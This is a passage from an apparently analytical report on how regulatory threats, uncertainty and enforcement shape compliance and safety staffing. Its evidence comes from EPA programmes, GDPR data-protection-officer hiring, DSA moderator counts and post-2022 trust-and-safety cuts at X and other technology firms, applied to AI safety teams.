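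If compliance took 1% of an industry's payroll until the end of 2005 and 0.7% from the start of 2006, the published figure would fall to 0.9% in 2006, 0.8% in 2007 and 0.7% in 2008, so a sudden cut would look gradual. If firms had instead made the cut a year earlier because they expected the law to loosen, the same decline would have started in 2005. The Energy Policy Act became law in August of that year. On a chart of yearly averages, it would be hard to tell the early cut from the later one.

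The Sarbanes-Oxley comparison avoids the averaging because it uses records of individual workplaces. In the headquarters states, the gap between public and private firms was close to zero before 2001. By November 2002, four months after the Act became law, it had reached about 0.14 points, half the average workplace's total spending on such work. Large companies can evidently add staff quickly. But Congress had debated the law for months before passing it, and a survey taken each November can't show whether the hiring started before or after the Act became law.

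### How much compliance labour firms have to cut

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) applied a similar method to confidential records of individual workplaces. It estimates that the average firm spent between 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance labour and, under a broader definition that includes tax compliance, 3.33% from 2002 to 2014. Both figures are well above the earlier index because the paper also counts people who do a little compliance work alongside other work, such as nurse practitioners and clerks who process insurance policies. On its conservative measure, even a compliance officer spends only 34% of the working week directly on government rules. The fall in oil and gas after 2005 and the rise after 2010 also appear in its data.

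At a company with 1,000 equally paid employees, 1.34% of the wage bill pays about 13 people. If looser rules let the company do without a quarter of that work, it would save about a third of 1% of its wage bill. A company that lays off a tenth of its staff is therefore cutting much more than the savings from deregulation would explain, even if its announcement mentions regulation.

The share also varies with firm size, peaking at about 500 employees, where it is about 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. Many rules don't apply to small firms, and large firms can spread the cost of specialists over more staff. A mid-sized AI developer might therefore save proportionally more from a repeal than a very large platform would.

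Differences between industries explain about 36% of the variation in compliance spending between workplaces, and differences between states explain only 0.1%. Most of the rest is variation between workplaces in the same industry. Two AI companies under the same Californian law could therefore have quite different compliance teams, and a cut at one would be weak evidence of the law's effect. The national average rose slowly, from 1.49% in 2002 to 1.59% in 2014, a period in which the presidency changed parties.

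A government can also loosen a rule by not enforcing it. An earlier version of the same paper, by Trebbi and Zhang (2023), tried to separate the effect of what the rules require from the effect of inspections. Requirements had a larger effect, although the estimates for enforcement were imprecise. If technology companies behave in the same way, weak enforcement would shrink their compliance teams less than a repeal would. One of the case studies in that version found that the Department of Education's directives to colleges on investigating sexual assault also affected the colleges' staffing, although the directives were not formal regulations.

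### Rules that were only a threat

Segerson's review treats voluntary schemes backed by a threat separately from schemes that pay firms, because threats raise issues that payments don't. One is how to measure the threat when testing the theory. A subsidy has a published amount, but nobody publishes the probability that a rule will pass, so researchers need a proxy for it.

A rule that an agency proposes but never brings into force comes closest to a pure threat. In June 2014 the EPA proposed the Clean Power Plan, which would have limited carbon dioxide from power plants. Lawsuits and then a new administration stopped it from taking effect. *Credible and Stable Regulation Encourages Voluntary Climate Action* (2018), an article by the policy researcher Lily Hsueh in The Regulatory Review, compares how fully American and foreign companies in the Fortune Global 500 voluntarily reported on their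 carbon emissions. The two groups had about the same average score from 2011 to 2013, but the American companies scored higher in 2014.

Much of the response came from companies that already had an executive in charge of climate change. Among companies that reported at all, the plan was associated with a score about 14 points higher, out of 100, at those with such an executive than at those without one. Hsueh's explanation is that these companies could respond at low cost. If the same is true of AI, a company that has dismissed its safety staff will respond less to the next proposed law than one that kept them.

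But reporting on emissions costs much less than employing a research team. The data also end in 2015, before the Trump administration replaced the plan, so Hsueh could only predict that voluntary action would weaken afterward.

The EPA proposed wastewater limits for metal finishers, the workshops that plate and coat metal parts, in 1995 and stricter ones in 2001. It exempted them in 2003 after calculating that the rule would close half of the independent shops. In *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009) studied 199 of these plants, 65 of which had joined a voluntary programme with targets for 2002. Over the whole period, the programme made little if any difference to emissions. But plants that shifted away from the chemicals the rule would have covered cut their total emissions by more, and Brouhle and colleagues attribute this to the threat of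 regulation.

The measure is partly circular. If a plant emits 60 pounds of covered chemicals and 40 pounds of others, then cuts the covered ones to 20, its total falls from 100 pounds to 60 and the covered share falls from 60% to 33%. Both would fall whether the manager feared the EPA or had found a cheaper process. The study also tracks emissions to air, while the proposed rule was about water.

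In the same data, average air emissions per plant fell from 4,787 pounds in 2002 to 3,924 pounds in 2003, the year the exemption ended the threat, so emissions did not rise immediately. This is rough evidence, because one year is too short to show whether they would rise later, and a plant that has already bought cleaner equipment has little reason to remove it.

In the 1998 version of their paper on self-regulation, Maxwell and colleagues instead measured the threat by the share of each state's population that belonged to either of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. They studied 17 toxic chemicals that were not yet regulated, whose total emissions fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Factories in states with higher membership released less per dollar of goods shipped and made larger cuts over the period. Because pollution might affect who joins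 such groups or who lives in a state, they used membership as predicted from education, voting and other state characteristics.

Even so, states with many Sierra Club members differ from other states in more than their chance of passing a law. Their factory managers may care more about pollution, and their newspapers may cover it more. In 1989 the EPA also began publishing each plant's toxic releases. Maxwell and colleagues cite research showing that companies on the list lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day of publication, and that those whose shares fell furthest later cut their emissions more than their industry peers did. Maxwell and colleagues consider this consistent with a greater threat of regulation, but managers may simply have wanted to please investors.

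The EPA's 33/50 programme asked companies to cut the same 17 chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, with no penalty for refusing or missing the targets. The agency invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 joined. In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Innes and Sam (2008) found that firms in states with more Sierra Club members were more likely to join, as the theory of averting a law predicts. An enforcement action in the previous two years also raised a firm's chance of joining by 12 percentage points, from an average of about 50% in their sample.

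The firms in trouble seem to have benefited from joining. Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 joining had reduced inspections of a firm's plants by 37% and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44%, although the EPA had said it would not treat members more leniently. Firms therefore joined partly to get gentler treatment under existing laws. They would still have this motive if a new bill were defeated, but it would weaken if the agency stopped inspections altogether.

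Researchers disagree about how much the programme achieved. Innes and Sam estimate that it cut participants' emissions by more than 45% of their 1990 level, mostly in the first year. They cite an earlier estimate of below 19%, and an argument by Vidovic and Khanna that the effect disappears after accounting for the general trend, since emissions were also falling at firms that never joined.

Laboratory experiments don't need a stand-in for the threat, because the experimenter sets it. In *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution*, Suter, Segerson and colleagues (2010) tested conditional taxes, including the one that Segerson and Wu had analysed. The outcome depended critically on how severe the threatened tax was and whether the participants could talk to each other.

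Together, these results support the claim that firms do more voluntarily when they expect a rule. None is precise enough to show how much less firms would do if the chance of the rule fell by, say, 20 percentage points.

### Policy uncertainty and investment

The theory of waiting predicts that firms hold back when they can't tell what the rules will be. Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, tested this on American firms' spending on buildings and equipment, using an index of policy uncertainty based mainly on how often newspapers use certain words. The study covered 10,278 firms from 1987 to 2013, according to Szudejko (2016), *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment (Digest Summary)*. When uncertainty doubled, the rate of investment fell by about 8.7% on average, and the effect could last up to eight quarters. The effect was stronger at firms whose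 investments are hard to reverse, as the theory predicts, and at firms that depend on government spending.

If hiring of safety staff responded in the same way, a company that had planned to hire 20 people would hire about 18. That difference would be hard to notice from outside the company and even harder to attribute to regulation. The comparison is loose because the index covers taxes and government spending as well as regulation. The index also tends to rise when the economy weakens, and it nearly tripled during the financial crisis. Gulen and Ion estimate that policy uncertainty may explain about a third of the 32% fall in investment between 2007 and 2009.

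Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht found that some German electricity producers invested despite not knowing how Europe's emissions trading rules would develop, partly to secure resources they needed to compete. In *Does Policy Uncertainty Affect Mergers and Acquisitions?*, Bonaime, Gulen and Ion (2017) found that uncertainty has less effect on deals that firms can't delay because of competition, and on deals that reduce a firm's risk. Both exceptions could apply to hiring AI safety researchers. A company that postpones an offer may lose the candidate to a rival, and hiring someone who can test for dangerous capabilities hedges against several possible laws.

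Researchers can separate the effect of uncertainty about a rule from the effect of the rule itself, at least in share prices. *Return Dynamics of Reporting Regulation* examines European Union rules on company reporting between 2000 and 2022. When an event settled what the rules would be, share prices rose in the following quarter, and more so where uncertainty had been greater. The gain then faded. Changes in the scope and content of the rules affected prices only in the second quarter, presumably because investors needed time to work out what they meant. Staffing can't be inferred from share prices, but the same approach could be useful for events such as the postponement of the AI Act, which loosened the rules and ended uncertainty about them on the same day.

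### Voluntary action and support for regulation

Firms' behaviour can also affect the threat of regulation. In experiments reported in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes, then measured how much regulation they wanted. According to Dana and Nadler, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, the experiments covered six environmental issues, including a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict government rules.

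The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The 2017 draft reported an effect only when nearly all of them took part.

These results support the reverse causation in Fleckinger and Glachant's model, in which voluntary effort makes a law less likely. Studies that compare industries at a single moment will therefore tend to underestimate how much the threat of a law matters. The Clean Power Plan is more informative because it was proposed on a known date, and until then American companies' disclosure had followed the same trend as foreign companies' disclosure.

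The need for nearly everyone to join also suggests why cuts might spread. If a safety team helps to hold off a law only while all the leading AI companies have one, a company that closes its team makes the others' teams less useful politically. Rivals might then make cuts within months, even though no politician had said anything new. A cluster of cuts is therefore weak evidence that companies were all reacting to the same change in Washington. Nobody in these experiments was asked about AI, though, and people may be harder to reassure about a dangerous model than about food packaging.

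### Which findings carry over to safety teams

The findings on compliance labour apply best to compliance teams at technology companies, which do much the same work as those in banks and oil companies. When a legal duty ends, some of these jobs should disappear too. The effect of expecting it to end is much less certain, because the clearest evidence of a response to a proposal alone comes from carbon reporting and shows increased effort.

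The Regulation Index would be close to useless for measuring AI safety teams, even with perfect data. Official statistics would probably class an alignment researcher as a computer scientist, an occupation with few tasks that mention laws or compliance. Suppose a company has 1,000 equally paid employees, including ten who work full-time on compliance and 50 who work on alignment. If it dismisses all 50 alignment employees, its index rises from 1% to about 1.05%, because the same ten compliance employees make up a larger share of the payroll. In trust and safety, the index might catch the lawyer who writes a platform's risk assessments but would probably miss the moderators.

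The pollution studies are more relevant to these teams because they deal with work that no law required. A weaker threat of regulation would probably also reduce voluntary safety work in most cases, subject to the exceptions in Lyon and Maxwell's model. That work could shrink faster than voluntary pollution control once the threat recedes, and outsiders might take longer to notice. A company can dismiss a safety team more easily than a factory can undo a cleaner process, and AI companies publish no yearly count of their safety researchers comparable to the toxic-release reports that American factories had to file.

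The uncertainty results are mainly relevant to hiring specialists, and capital spending slowed by less than a tenth when uncertainty doubled. On this evidence, policy uncertainty alone is unlikely to explain why a company would halve its safety team within a few months.

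## Hiring after the European privacy and platform laws

Oil companies and metal finishers employ few people whose work resembles a moderator's, so evidence from technology companies is useful even where the measurements are cruder. Two European laws provide some of that evidence. The GDPR created a specific job, the data protection officer, and gave organisations two years' notice. The DSA makes the largest platforms publish how many moderators they have. Both laws are still in force, so the evidence covers hiring before a rule takes effect and staffing afterwards, but not what happens when a rule is repealed.

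### Who must appoint a data protection officer

Article 37 of the GDPR requires every public authority except the courts to appoint a data protection officer (DPO). The duty also covers organisations whose core activities involve large-scale, regular and systematic monitoring of people, such as advertising networks, or large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as hospitals. The officer advises the organisation on its duties, checks whether it meets them, trains staff and deals with the regulator. Several organisations can share an officer, and an outside firm can supply one.

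The best-known forecasts came from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which trains and certifies people for this work. When the European Parliament passed the GDPR in April 2016, IAPP's *Study: At Least 28,000 DPOs Needed to Meet GDPR Requirements* combined official business statistics with assumptions about which organizations would need a data protection officer (DPO). It included every bank and life insurer, but at most half of large airlines, hotels and accounting firms, and one officer for every five large public agencies. It left out companies with 250 or fewer employees. Later that year Pfeifle and Heimes, in *Study: GDPR's Global Reach to Require at Least 75,000 DPOs Worldwide*, extended the estimate to other countries based on how much they trade with the EU.

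Both forecasts turned out far too low. In May 2019, about a year after the GDPR began to apply, Fennessy's *Study: An Estimated 500K Organizations Have Registered DPOs Across Europe* reported at least 376,306 registrations, based on figures from regulators in 12 countries. She estimated registrations in the remaining countries from the number of companies in each.

The 500,000 are organisations, and there were far fewer officers than that. In France, almost 52,000 organisations shared just under 18,000 officers. Germany accounted for close to 200,000 organisations, but German law had required such officers before the GDPR. If the French ratio held outside Germany, the other 300,000 organisations had about 104,000 officers, nearly four times the first forecast.

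Most of these officers were probably not new recruits either. In a survey that Pfeifle and Heimes describe, four in ten companies planned to give the title to their current head of privacy, and half planned to choose or train another employee. Fewer than 10% expected to recruit or use an outside firm. The respondents were people the IAPP already knew, so they probably came from companies with more privacy staff than most. Even so, the number of officers overstates the number of jobs the law created, and would overstate the number lost if the EU dropped the requirement.

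Some organisations would keep a data protection officer even if the law didn't require one. IAPP's *Only 9% of Privacy Pros Report Full Compliance with GDPR, Research Finds* reported that nearly three in four organisations covered by the GDPR had an officer in 2019, including those that didn't legally need one. In IAPP and EY's *IAPP-EY Annual Privacy Governance Report 2018*, nearly half of the organisations with an officer said they had appointed one because the role was valuable, and not only because the law required it. The respondents work in privacy, so they have an interest in seeing the role as valuable.

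### Hiring before the deadline and after the first fines

The GDPR was adopted in April 2016, but regulators could not fine anyone under it until May 2018. Companies knew the rule was coming but could put off hiring until nearer the deadline. Late in 2016, Pfeifle and Heimes described many companies as being in "wait-and-see mode". These companies may have been waiting for guidance on the data protection officer's role, which regulators had not yet published.

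Much of the hiring seems to have come later in the two-year period. IAPP and EY surveyed 550 in-house privacy staff and weighted the answers to match the company sizes in the previous year's survey. The average number of full-time staff in a privacy programme rose from 6.8 in 2017 to 10 in 2018. Companies expanded their teams before the first large GDPR fine, €50 million against Google in France in January 2019. This is good evidence that a firmly expected rule is enough to start hiring.

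However, the median team had two people in both years, and a few very large programmes pulled up the average. Many organisations also had staff in other departments who spent all or part of their time on privacy. Adding up the survey's averages for all these groups shows more modest growth.

| Average number of employees per organisation | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Working full-time on privacy | 12.0 | 17.5 |
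| Working part-time on privacy | 22.3 | 18.4 |
| Total | 34.3 | 35.9 |

The number of full-time staff rose by 46%, but the total number of staff rose by only 5%. These figures suggest that companies responded to the GDPR mainly by giving the work to specialists instead of spreading it among people with other jobs. The comparison is rough because different people answered the survey each year, and the share of respondents in the EU rose by 15 percentage points. That shift probably hides some growth in full-time staff, since European firms in the survey tended to have fewer full-time staff than American firms.

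The average privacy budget, by contrast, fell from $2.1 million in 2017 to $1 million in 2018, and budgets at the largest organisations fell from as much as $6 million or $7 million to between $1 million and $2 million. IAPP and EY attributed the fall to the end of preparations for the law and to earlier overspending that companies had to make up for. More than half of respondents said their organisation still didn't fully comply. So a compliance budget can halve in the year a strict law takes effect, even when nobody expects deregulation. A similar fall before a repeal could also come from a company finishing a large one-off project.

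The effect of the first large fines is harder to isolate. The IAPP said in 2019 that record penalties had got the attention of company boards. Its *2019 Salary Report* (2019) said the privacy profession had "exploded" over the previous two years, but those years began before the GDPR applied and ended after the Google fine. Fennessy's count came only four months after that fine, and many of the organisations in it had needed an officer since May 2018. Monthly data on job advertisements would separate the two periods much better than annual surveys.

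### Privacy teams in 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys show smaller privacy teams. ISACA, an association for information security, audit and privacy professionals, asks its members about staffing each year. The median privacy team had nine people in 2024 and eight in 2025, according to ISACA's *Exploring the State of Privacy in 2025* (2025). In the next survey, of more than 1,800 people worldwide, ISACA (2026) found a median of five. Half the respondents expected their budget to fall in the following year, and 22% expected it to rise.

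The worldwide decline is unlikely to have been a response to the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR. ISACA's *The State of Privacy in 2026* (2026), published in January 2026, reports that the median among its 485 respondents in Europe was five in both 2025 and 2026. The decline therefore came mostly from other regions, where fewer employers depend on the GDPR, and it had begun before the proposal.

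European respondents were slightly more pessimistic about budgets, with 54% expecting a cut. Expected deregulation could explain the difference of four percentage points, but so could a weak economy or chance. The work didn't seem to be running out, since 47% of respondents worldwide said their technical privacy roles were understaffed. Automation may have contributed to the fall in median staff from eight to five, as the share of respondents with no plans to use AI for privacy tasks fell from 36% in 2024 to 26% in 2026. But the lower median doesn't mean that a typical company lost three people, because a different mix of companies answers each year.

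### What the DSA requires of very large platforms

The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 41 requires each of them to have a compliance function that is independent of its operational departments. The function has one or more compliance officers and is led by a senior manager, who reports directly to the company's management body and can't be removed without its approval. The officers check that the company has assessed its risks properly, organise the yearly independent audit, advise staff and deal with the European Commission. The article requires the function to have enough authority and resources but doesn't define "enough".

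The compliance officers' work follows from the other duties on very large platforms, summarised in *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). A platform must assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, give researchers access to data, and keep a public archive of its advertisements. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

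Moderators have less explicit protection. In a January 2025 answer to the European Parliament about changes at TikTok, Virkkunen (2025), the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the DSA "does not prescribe any specific rules about the resources" for moderation. Platforms must still enforce their own rules diligently and have qualified staff oversee complaints. She added that the largest platforms should "dedicate enough resources" to moderation. A platform may therefore cut moderators if its moderation system still works well enough, and the Commission has to show otherwise.

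In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a very large search engine, along with the platforms Reddit and Roblox. OpenAI will therefore need a compliance function for ChatGPT in the EU. Its first report on moderators is due within six months of the designation, in early 2027. The report will contain little about OpenAI's alignment researchers, because they don't moderate content.

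### Moderator counts from 2023 to 2026

Article 42 of the DSA requires very large platforms to report every six months on the "human resources" they devote to moderating content in the EU, broken down by official language. They must also describe these people's qualifications and training. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* explains that the count should include contractors as well as employees, which makes it more complete than most company headcounts.

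The figures in the table come from these reports, as cited by Digital Watch in *X has by far the least number of content moderators among VLOPs* (very large online platforms), Kroet (2024) in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*, and the trade site Social Media Today.

| Platform | Moderators, by date of report | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2,294 (November 2023), 1,849 (spring 2024), 1,059 (February 2026) | Moderators worldwide |
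| TikTok | 6,125 (autumn 2023), 6,287 (spring 2024), 6,354 (October 2024), 3,674 (February 2026), 3,738 (August 2026) | People who moderate EU content |
| YouTube | 7,319 (autumn 2023) | People who review content in EU languages, some perhaps more than once |
| Meta | About 15,000 (spring 2024) | Reviewers for Facebook and Instagram worldwide |

X's moderator count fell by 54% and TikTok's by 39% while the DSA's moderation duties stayed fully in force. X had begun cutting staff after its sale in 2022, and TikTok was moving work to software, but the law did not prevent either company's cuts. TikTok's user numbers also grew. In spring 2024 it had one moderator for every 22,586 users in the EU, according to Social Media Today, and by the first half of 2026 it had one for about every 50,600.

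Each series is more useful for following one company over time than for comparing companies. Digital Watch compared X's 2,294 moderators with TikTok's 6,125 as if both groups worked only on European content, but X's team covers the whole world. Google asked readers not to add its per-language figures together, since a moderator who speaks German and French may be counted under both. LinkedIn left English out of its first report. Snapchat published a table headed "language support" and didn't mention moderation on the page. Meta warns in its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) that it couldn't always separate Facebook's data from that of its other services.

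Even one company's total can hide large changes in its moderation staff. TikTok's moderator count rose by 67 between the spring and October 2024 reports, while Kroet's figures by language show that English-language moderators fell from 2,334 to 1,498, German-language ones from 837 to 597, and French-language ones by 16, a combined loss of 1,092. Over the same period, moderators who need no particular language, because they check things like profile photos, rose from 413 to 1,508, a gain of 1,095. The numbers match so closely that TikTok may have reclassified many of the same people. If it replaced them instead, it had far fewer moderators who could judge whether a post in German was insulting.

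X's reports show something like the reverse. The first listed 81 German speakers, 52 French speakers, 41 Portuguese speakers and one Dutch speaker (DutchNews.nl, *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team*, 2023). A later edition of X's *DSA Transparency Report* gives a total of 1,275 moderators, 44% fewer than the first. Yet it lists 69 moderators whose main language is German and 71 who speak it as a second language. For French, the figures are 67 and 74. If nobody is counted twice under the same language, X had 140 German speakers and 141 French speakers, many more than before. Portuguese speakers fell to 27, and the report listed no Dutch speakers.

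This could mean that X protected the staff it needed for its two largest EU languages after English while it cut elsewhere, or that it had started listing second languages more carefully. The report is too imprecise to show which. Its table of moderators by years of experience adds up to 1,329, not 1,275. About a third of them had been in the role for less than a year, so X was still recruiting moderators or moving people into the job while the total fell.

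Since July 2025 all platforms have had to use a common reporting template, and they published the first reports in that format in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The template separates internal from external moderators, as the data analyst Maynard notes in a dashboard that combines the reports of 33 services. This should show whether a platform is outsourcing moderation work or ending it, but the change of format may also have affected the totals. Social Media Today calculated that TikTok's count had already fallen by 26% in the first half of 2025, which implies about 4,500 people. Some of the further drop to 3,674 could come from the new way of counting.

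The counts also leave out engineers who build detection tools and policy specialists who write the rules. They don't show how much moderation the remaining people do, which a company can reduce without dismissing any moderators. The Danish report *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites a study by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta reduced moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025 after changing its policies.

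### How quickly the Commission enforced the DSA

The Commission started its first DSA investigation in December 2023. Kroet reports in *EU Commission ramping up digital platform enforcement* that by spring 2025 it was investigating X, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, AliExpress and Temu, and had not finished any cases. The Commission had 81 people working on the DSA in 2024 and 127 by April 2025, or about five for each of the 25 platforms it supervised at the time. It wanted 200 by the end of 2025, but recruitment had taken longer than planned.

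In May 2024 the Commission sent X a formal request for information about its reduced moderation resources (EUbusiness, *Brussels asks X for answers on content moderation*, 2024). But the Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for a misleading verification badge, a poor advertising archive and obstacles for researchers, all of which X could correct without hiring moderators.

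Larger penalties followed in 2026, when the Commission fined Temu and then AliExpress (Chávarri, 2026, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*). The AliExpress fine of €550 million, on 20 July, was the largest under the DSA up to then. The Commission imposed it because the company had failed to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*). Four days later the Commission sent TikTok preliminary findings that its accounts for minors were not safe enough (IDPC, 2026, *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*). It has also preliminarily found Meta in breach over scam advertisements. Preliminary findings don't carry a fine, and a company can still avoid one by agreeing to binding changes.

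No platform paid a DSA fine for more than two years after the Act began to apply to the largest ones, and most of the fall in X's and TikTok's moderator counts happened in that time. In the expected-penalty model, a company that sees no fines will lower its estimate of the risk and cut staff, even though the law hasn't changed. That may have happened here, but X's owner and TikTok's engineers had their own reasons to want fewer moderators. TikTok added 64 people in the first half of 2026, after the fines had begun, but that increase of less than 2% is too small to show that enforcement reversed the trend.

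### Whether documentation displaces safety work

A law can also change what safety staff do without changing how many there are. Keller (2024), a former Google lawyer who runs a programme on platform regulation at Stanford, argues in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* that the DSA and similar laws are turning trust and safety into a compliance job. According to Keller, each time YouTube removes a comment, it must file a report with more than a dozen data points in an EU database and choose the reason from a fixed list. By October 2024 the database held over nine billion such reports. Auditors also examine the platform every year. They aren't supposed to judge its speech rules, so they ask what process and what data produced them.

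Keller believes this moves money and people from deciding what to do about harmful posts to documenting how those decisions were made. A moderator at a smaller platform complained to her about spending too many hours on tasks that were "not keeping anybody safe". Another said the new procedures left little room to try out ideas. Teams may also focus on what regulators can easily measure, such as how fast they close a complaint, and neglect cases that need thought. Keller accepts that large platforms should be accountable, and that this requires consistent procedures and records.

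Accounts from two anonymous moderators don't show how common the problem is, and the published moderator counts are only of limited help. If documentation had pushed moderators out of their jobs, the effect should have been strongest when the duties were new. TikTok's total rose slightly in the DSA's first year and fell later, and X began its cuts before the Act applied to it. But headcounts don't show whether the moderators who remain spend their time differently. If 100 moderators each spend a fifth of the week on forms, the platform loses the equivalent of 20 moderators' work but still reports 100.

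Audit results fit Keller's account somewhat better. The consultancy KPMG compared the DSA audits and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on moderation duties, especially handling complaints, giving priority to approved "trusted flaggers" and acting against misuse. A company that wants fewer negative opinions will staff these procedures first. Still, not all of this work is paperwork for its own sake, because a working complaints system would help users whose accounts a platform has wrongly suspended.

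The GDPR is a useful comparison because it also produced a great deal of documentation. In the IAPP and EY survey, 76% of firms said it had motivated them to delete data, and another 21% intended to. Deleted data can't leak, so the compliance work led to at least one practical improvement. In *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms*, the Commission similarly credits the DSA with an increase in the resources platforms devote to elections, starting with Slovakia's in September 2023. However, the Commission is assessing its own law and gives no figures for the increase.

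The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Ari Waldman share Keller's worry that companies will replace action with paperwork. Jackson (2025), in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?*, replies that they have misidentified the cause. He attributes the recent spread of AI spam, fake nude images and violent hate speech to companies that seem not to care about the consequences, and finds it odd to hear self-governance praised after Meta loosened its hate speech rules. In his view, social pressure and the threat of regulation drove many of trust and safety's most important achievements over the past fifteen years, more than regulation itself did.

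Keller is more convincing about how moderators spend their day at platforms that try to comply, but Jackson is more convincing about why some platforms stopped trying. The effect of deregulation would depend on why a company employs these staff. If the EU cut the DSA's reporting duties, a company that values safety for its own sake could move the staff it no longer needed for reports back to investigating new kinds of abuse, while a company that employs them only because of the law would cut their jobs to save the salaries.

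## Staff cuts at online platforms since 2022

The first large cuts, and the best documented, were at Twitter, now called X, which Elon Musk bought at the end of October 2022. In June 2023, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to ask X Corp., the platform's owner, how many safety staff were left. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) gives the company's figures for the day before the sale and for 31 May 2023. The last row of the table uses Musk's count from April 2023, which Fortune (2023) reported.

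| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | -30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | -80% |
| Moderators employed directly | 107 | 51 | -52% |
| Moderators employed by contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | -12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | -78% |
| The whole company | about 7,800 | about 1,500 (April) | -81% |

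### Safety jobs against all jobs at Twitter

The 30% fall in trust and safety staff is hard to compare with the 81% cut across the company, because most trust and safety staff worked for contractors and Musk's figures seem to cover mainly Twitter's own employees. Safety engineers and public policy staff are a fairer comparison, and Twitter cut both groups about as deeply as the rest of the company. As far as these figures show, the share of employees working on safety did not fall. Safety engineers went from 3.6% of employees before the sale to 3.7% after it, and directly employed moderators went from 1.4% to 3.4%.

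The company-wide headcount is the least reliable figure in this calculation. AllSides' *Musk slashes Twitter down to about 1,000 employees* (2023) cites two unnamed people who said about 1,000 employees remained by May 2023, and Musk hadn't said whether his figure of 1,500 included contractors. A smaller headcount would make the safety share even higher, so this uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion.

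X Corp.'s own answers also have problems. eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* says that several were "incorrect, significantly incomplete or irrelevant" when the deadline passed, and the company corrected some later. The published figures still list 111 trust and safety staff in the Asia-Pacific region before the sale, contractors included, but 2,053 moderators in the same region, so X Corp. must have used more than one definition of trust and safety. The worldwide total may therefore not include the moderators. If it does, subtracting them shows that all other safety staff fell by 63%.

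Safety work slowed even though safety staff remained a steady share of the workforce, because the number of posts to check didn't shrink with the payroll. Based on Australian figures, reports of hateful conduct averaged about 3,100 a day before the sale and 3,800 a day after it. The median time to answer a report rose from 10 to 12 hours for tweets and from 16 to 28 hours for direct messages. Julie Inman Grant, the commissioner, called the combination of staff cuts and thousands of restored accounts "a bit of a perfect storm".

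Musk attributed the cuts to Twitter's finances. The purchase left the company with almost $13 billion of debt and interest payments of about $1.5 billion a year, and advertisers were leaving. Musk said Twitter had four months' cash when he took over. He put its negative cash flow at $3 billion (Reuters, *Musk says Twitter is roughly breaking even, has 1,500 employees*, 2023). A company in that position would cut staff under almost any regulation.

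The new owner's views on moderation probably mattered too. Twitter disbanded its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers, in December 2022. Citing unnamed sources, Wagner (2023) reported in *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety* that the company dismissed at least a dozen more people in Dublin and Singapore in January, including staff who worked on misinformation, appeals and state media. Ella Irwin, then head of trust and safety, confirmed some cuts but denied that they targeted all of those areas. She said the company was merging teams and closing those with too little work, and had added staff for appeals. The eSafety figures can't show whether Musk singled out work on hate speech, because Twitter had no staff dedicated to it before or after the sale.

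Expected deregulation explains the staff cuts at Twitter poorly. In the model with recruiting costs, companies should cut contractors first when a rule becomes less likely, but contractors were the group that shrank least at Twitter.

The cuts to contractors came later. Twitter had 2,720 moderators, including employees and contractors, before the sale and 2,356 in May 2023, seven months after it. X's latest DSA report, from February 2026, lists 1,059. If both sets of figures count moderators the same way, more than three quarters of the loss came after May 2023, when Musk was already saying that the company roughly broke even. The takeover and the shortage of cash explain the loss of engineers much better than the loss of moderators.

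### Meta, Google, Twitch and Microsoft

Other technology companies laid off tens of thousands of people in the same months, including some who worked on safety. It is hard to say how many safety workers lost their jobs, because none of these companies published a breakdown like X Corp.'s. In the CNN article *‘It’s an especially bad time’*, Duffy (2023) collected what was known about three of the companies. The main claim about Google comes from *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety*, a guide from the Shorenstein Center, a media research centre at Harvard.

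| Company | What the company announced or confirmed | What rests on other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 21,000 layoffs in two rounds, with a shift back towards engineers | That the cuts hit trust and safety unusually hard |
| Google | About 12,000 layoffs | That a unit working on misinformation and radicalisation, evidently Jigsaw, lost a third of its staff |
| Twitch, owned by Amazon | Layoffs, in a blog post | That they included trust and safety and responsible AI staff, according to former employees and public posts |
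| Microsoft | Cuts to a team on AI ethics, with "hundreds of people" still doing such work elsewhere | That the team had been central to turning AI principles into guidance for product staff |

In one of the anonymous accounts from Twitch, a former safety employee told Duffy that the company had recently bought more outside capacity for handling reports, and that managers then felt comfortable cutting the team. The employee thought contractors could handle reports but not rethink the rules. If that is right, the total number of people handling reports, including contractors, might have held steady while the people who planned ahead lost their jobs.

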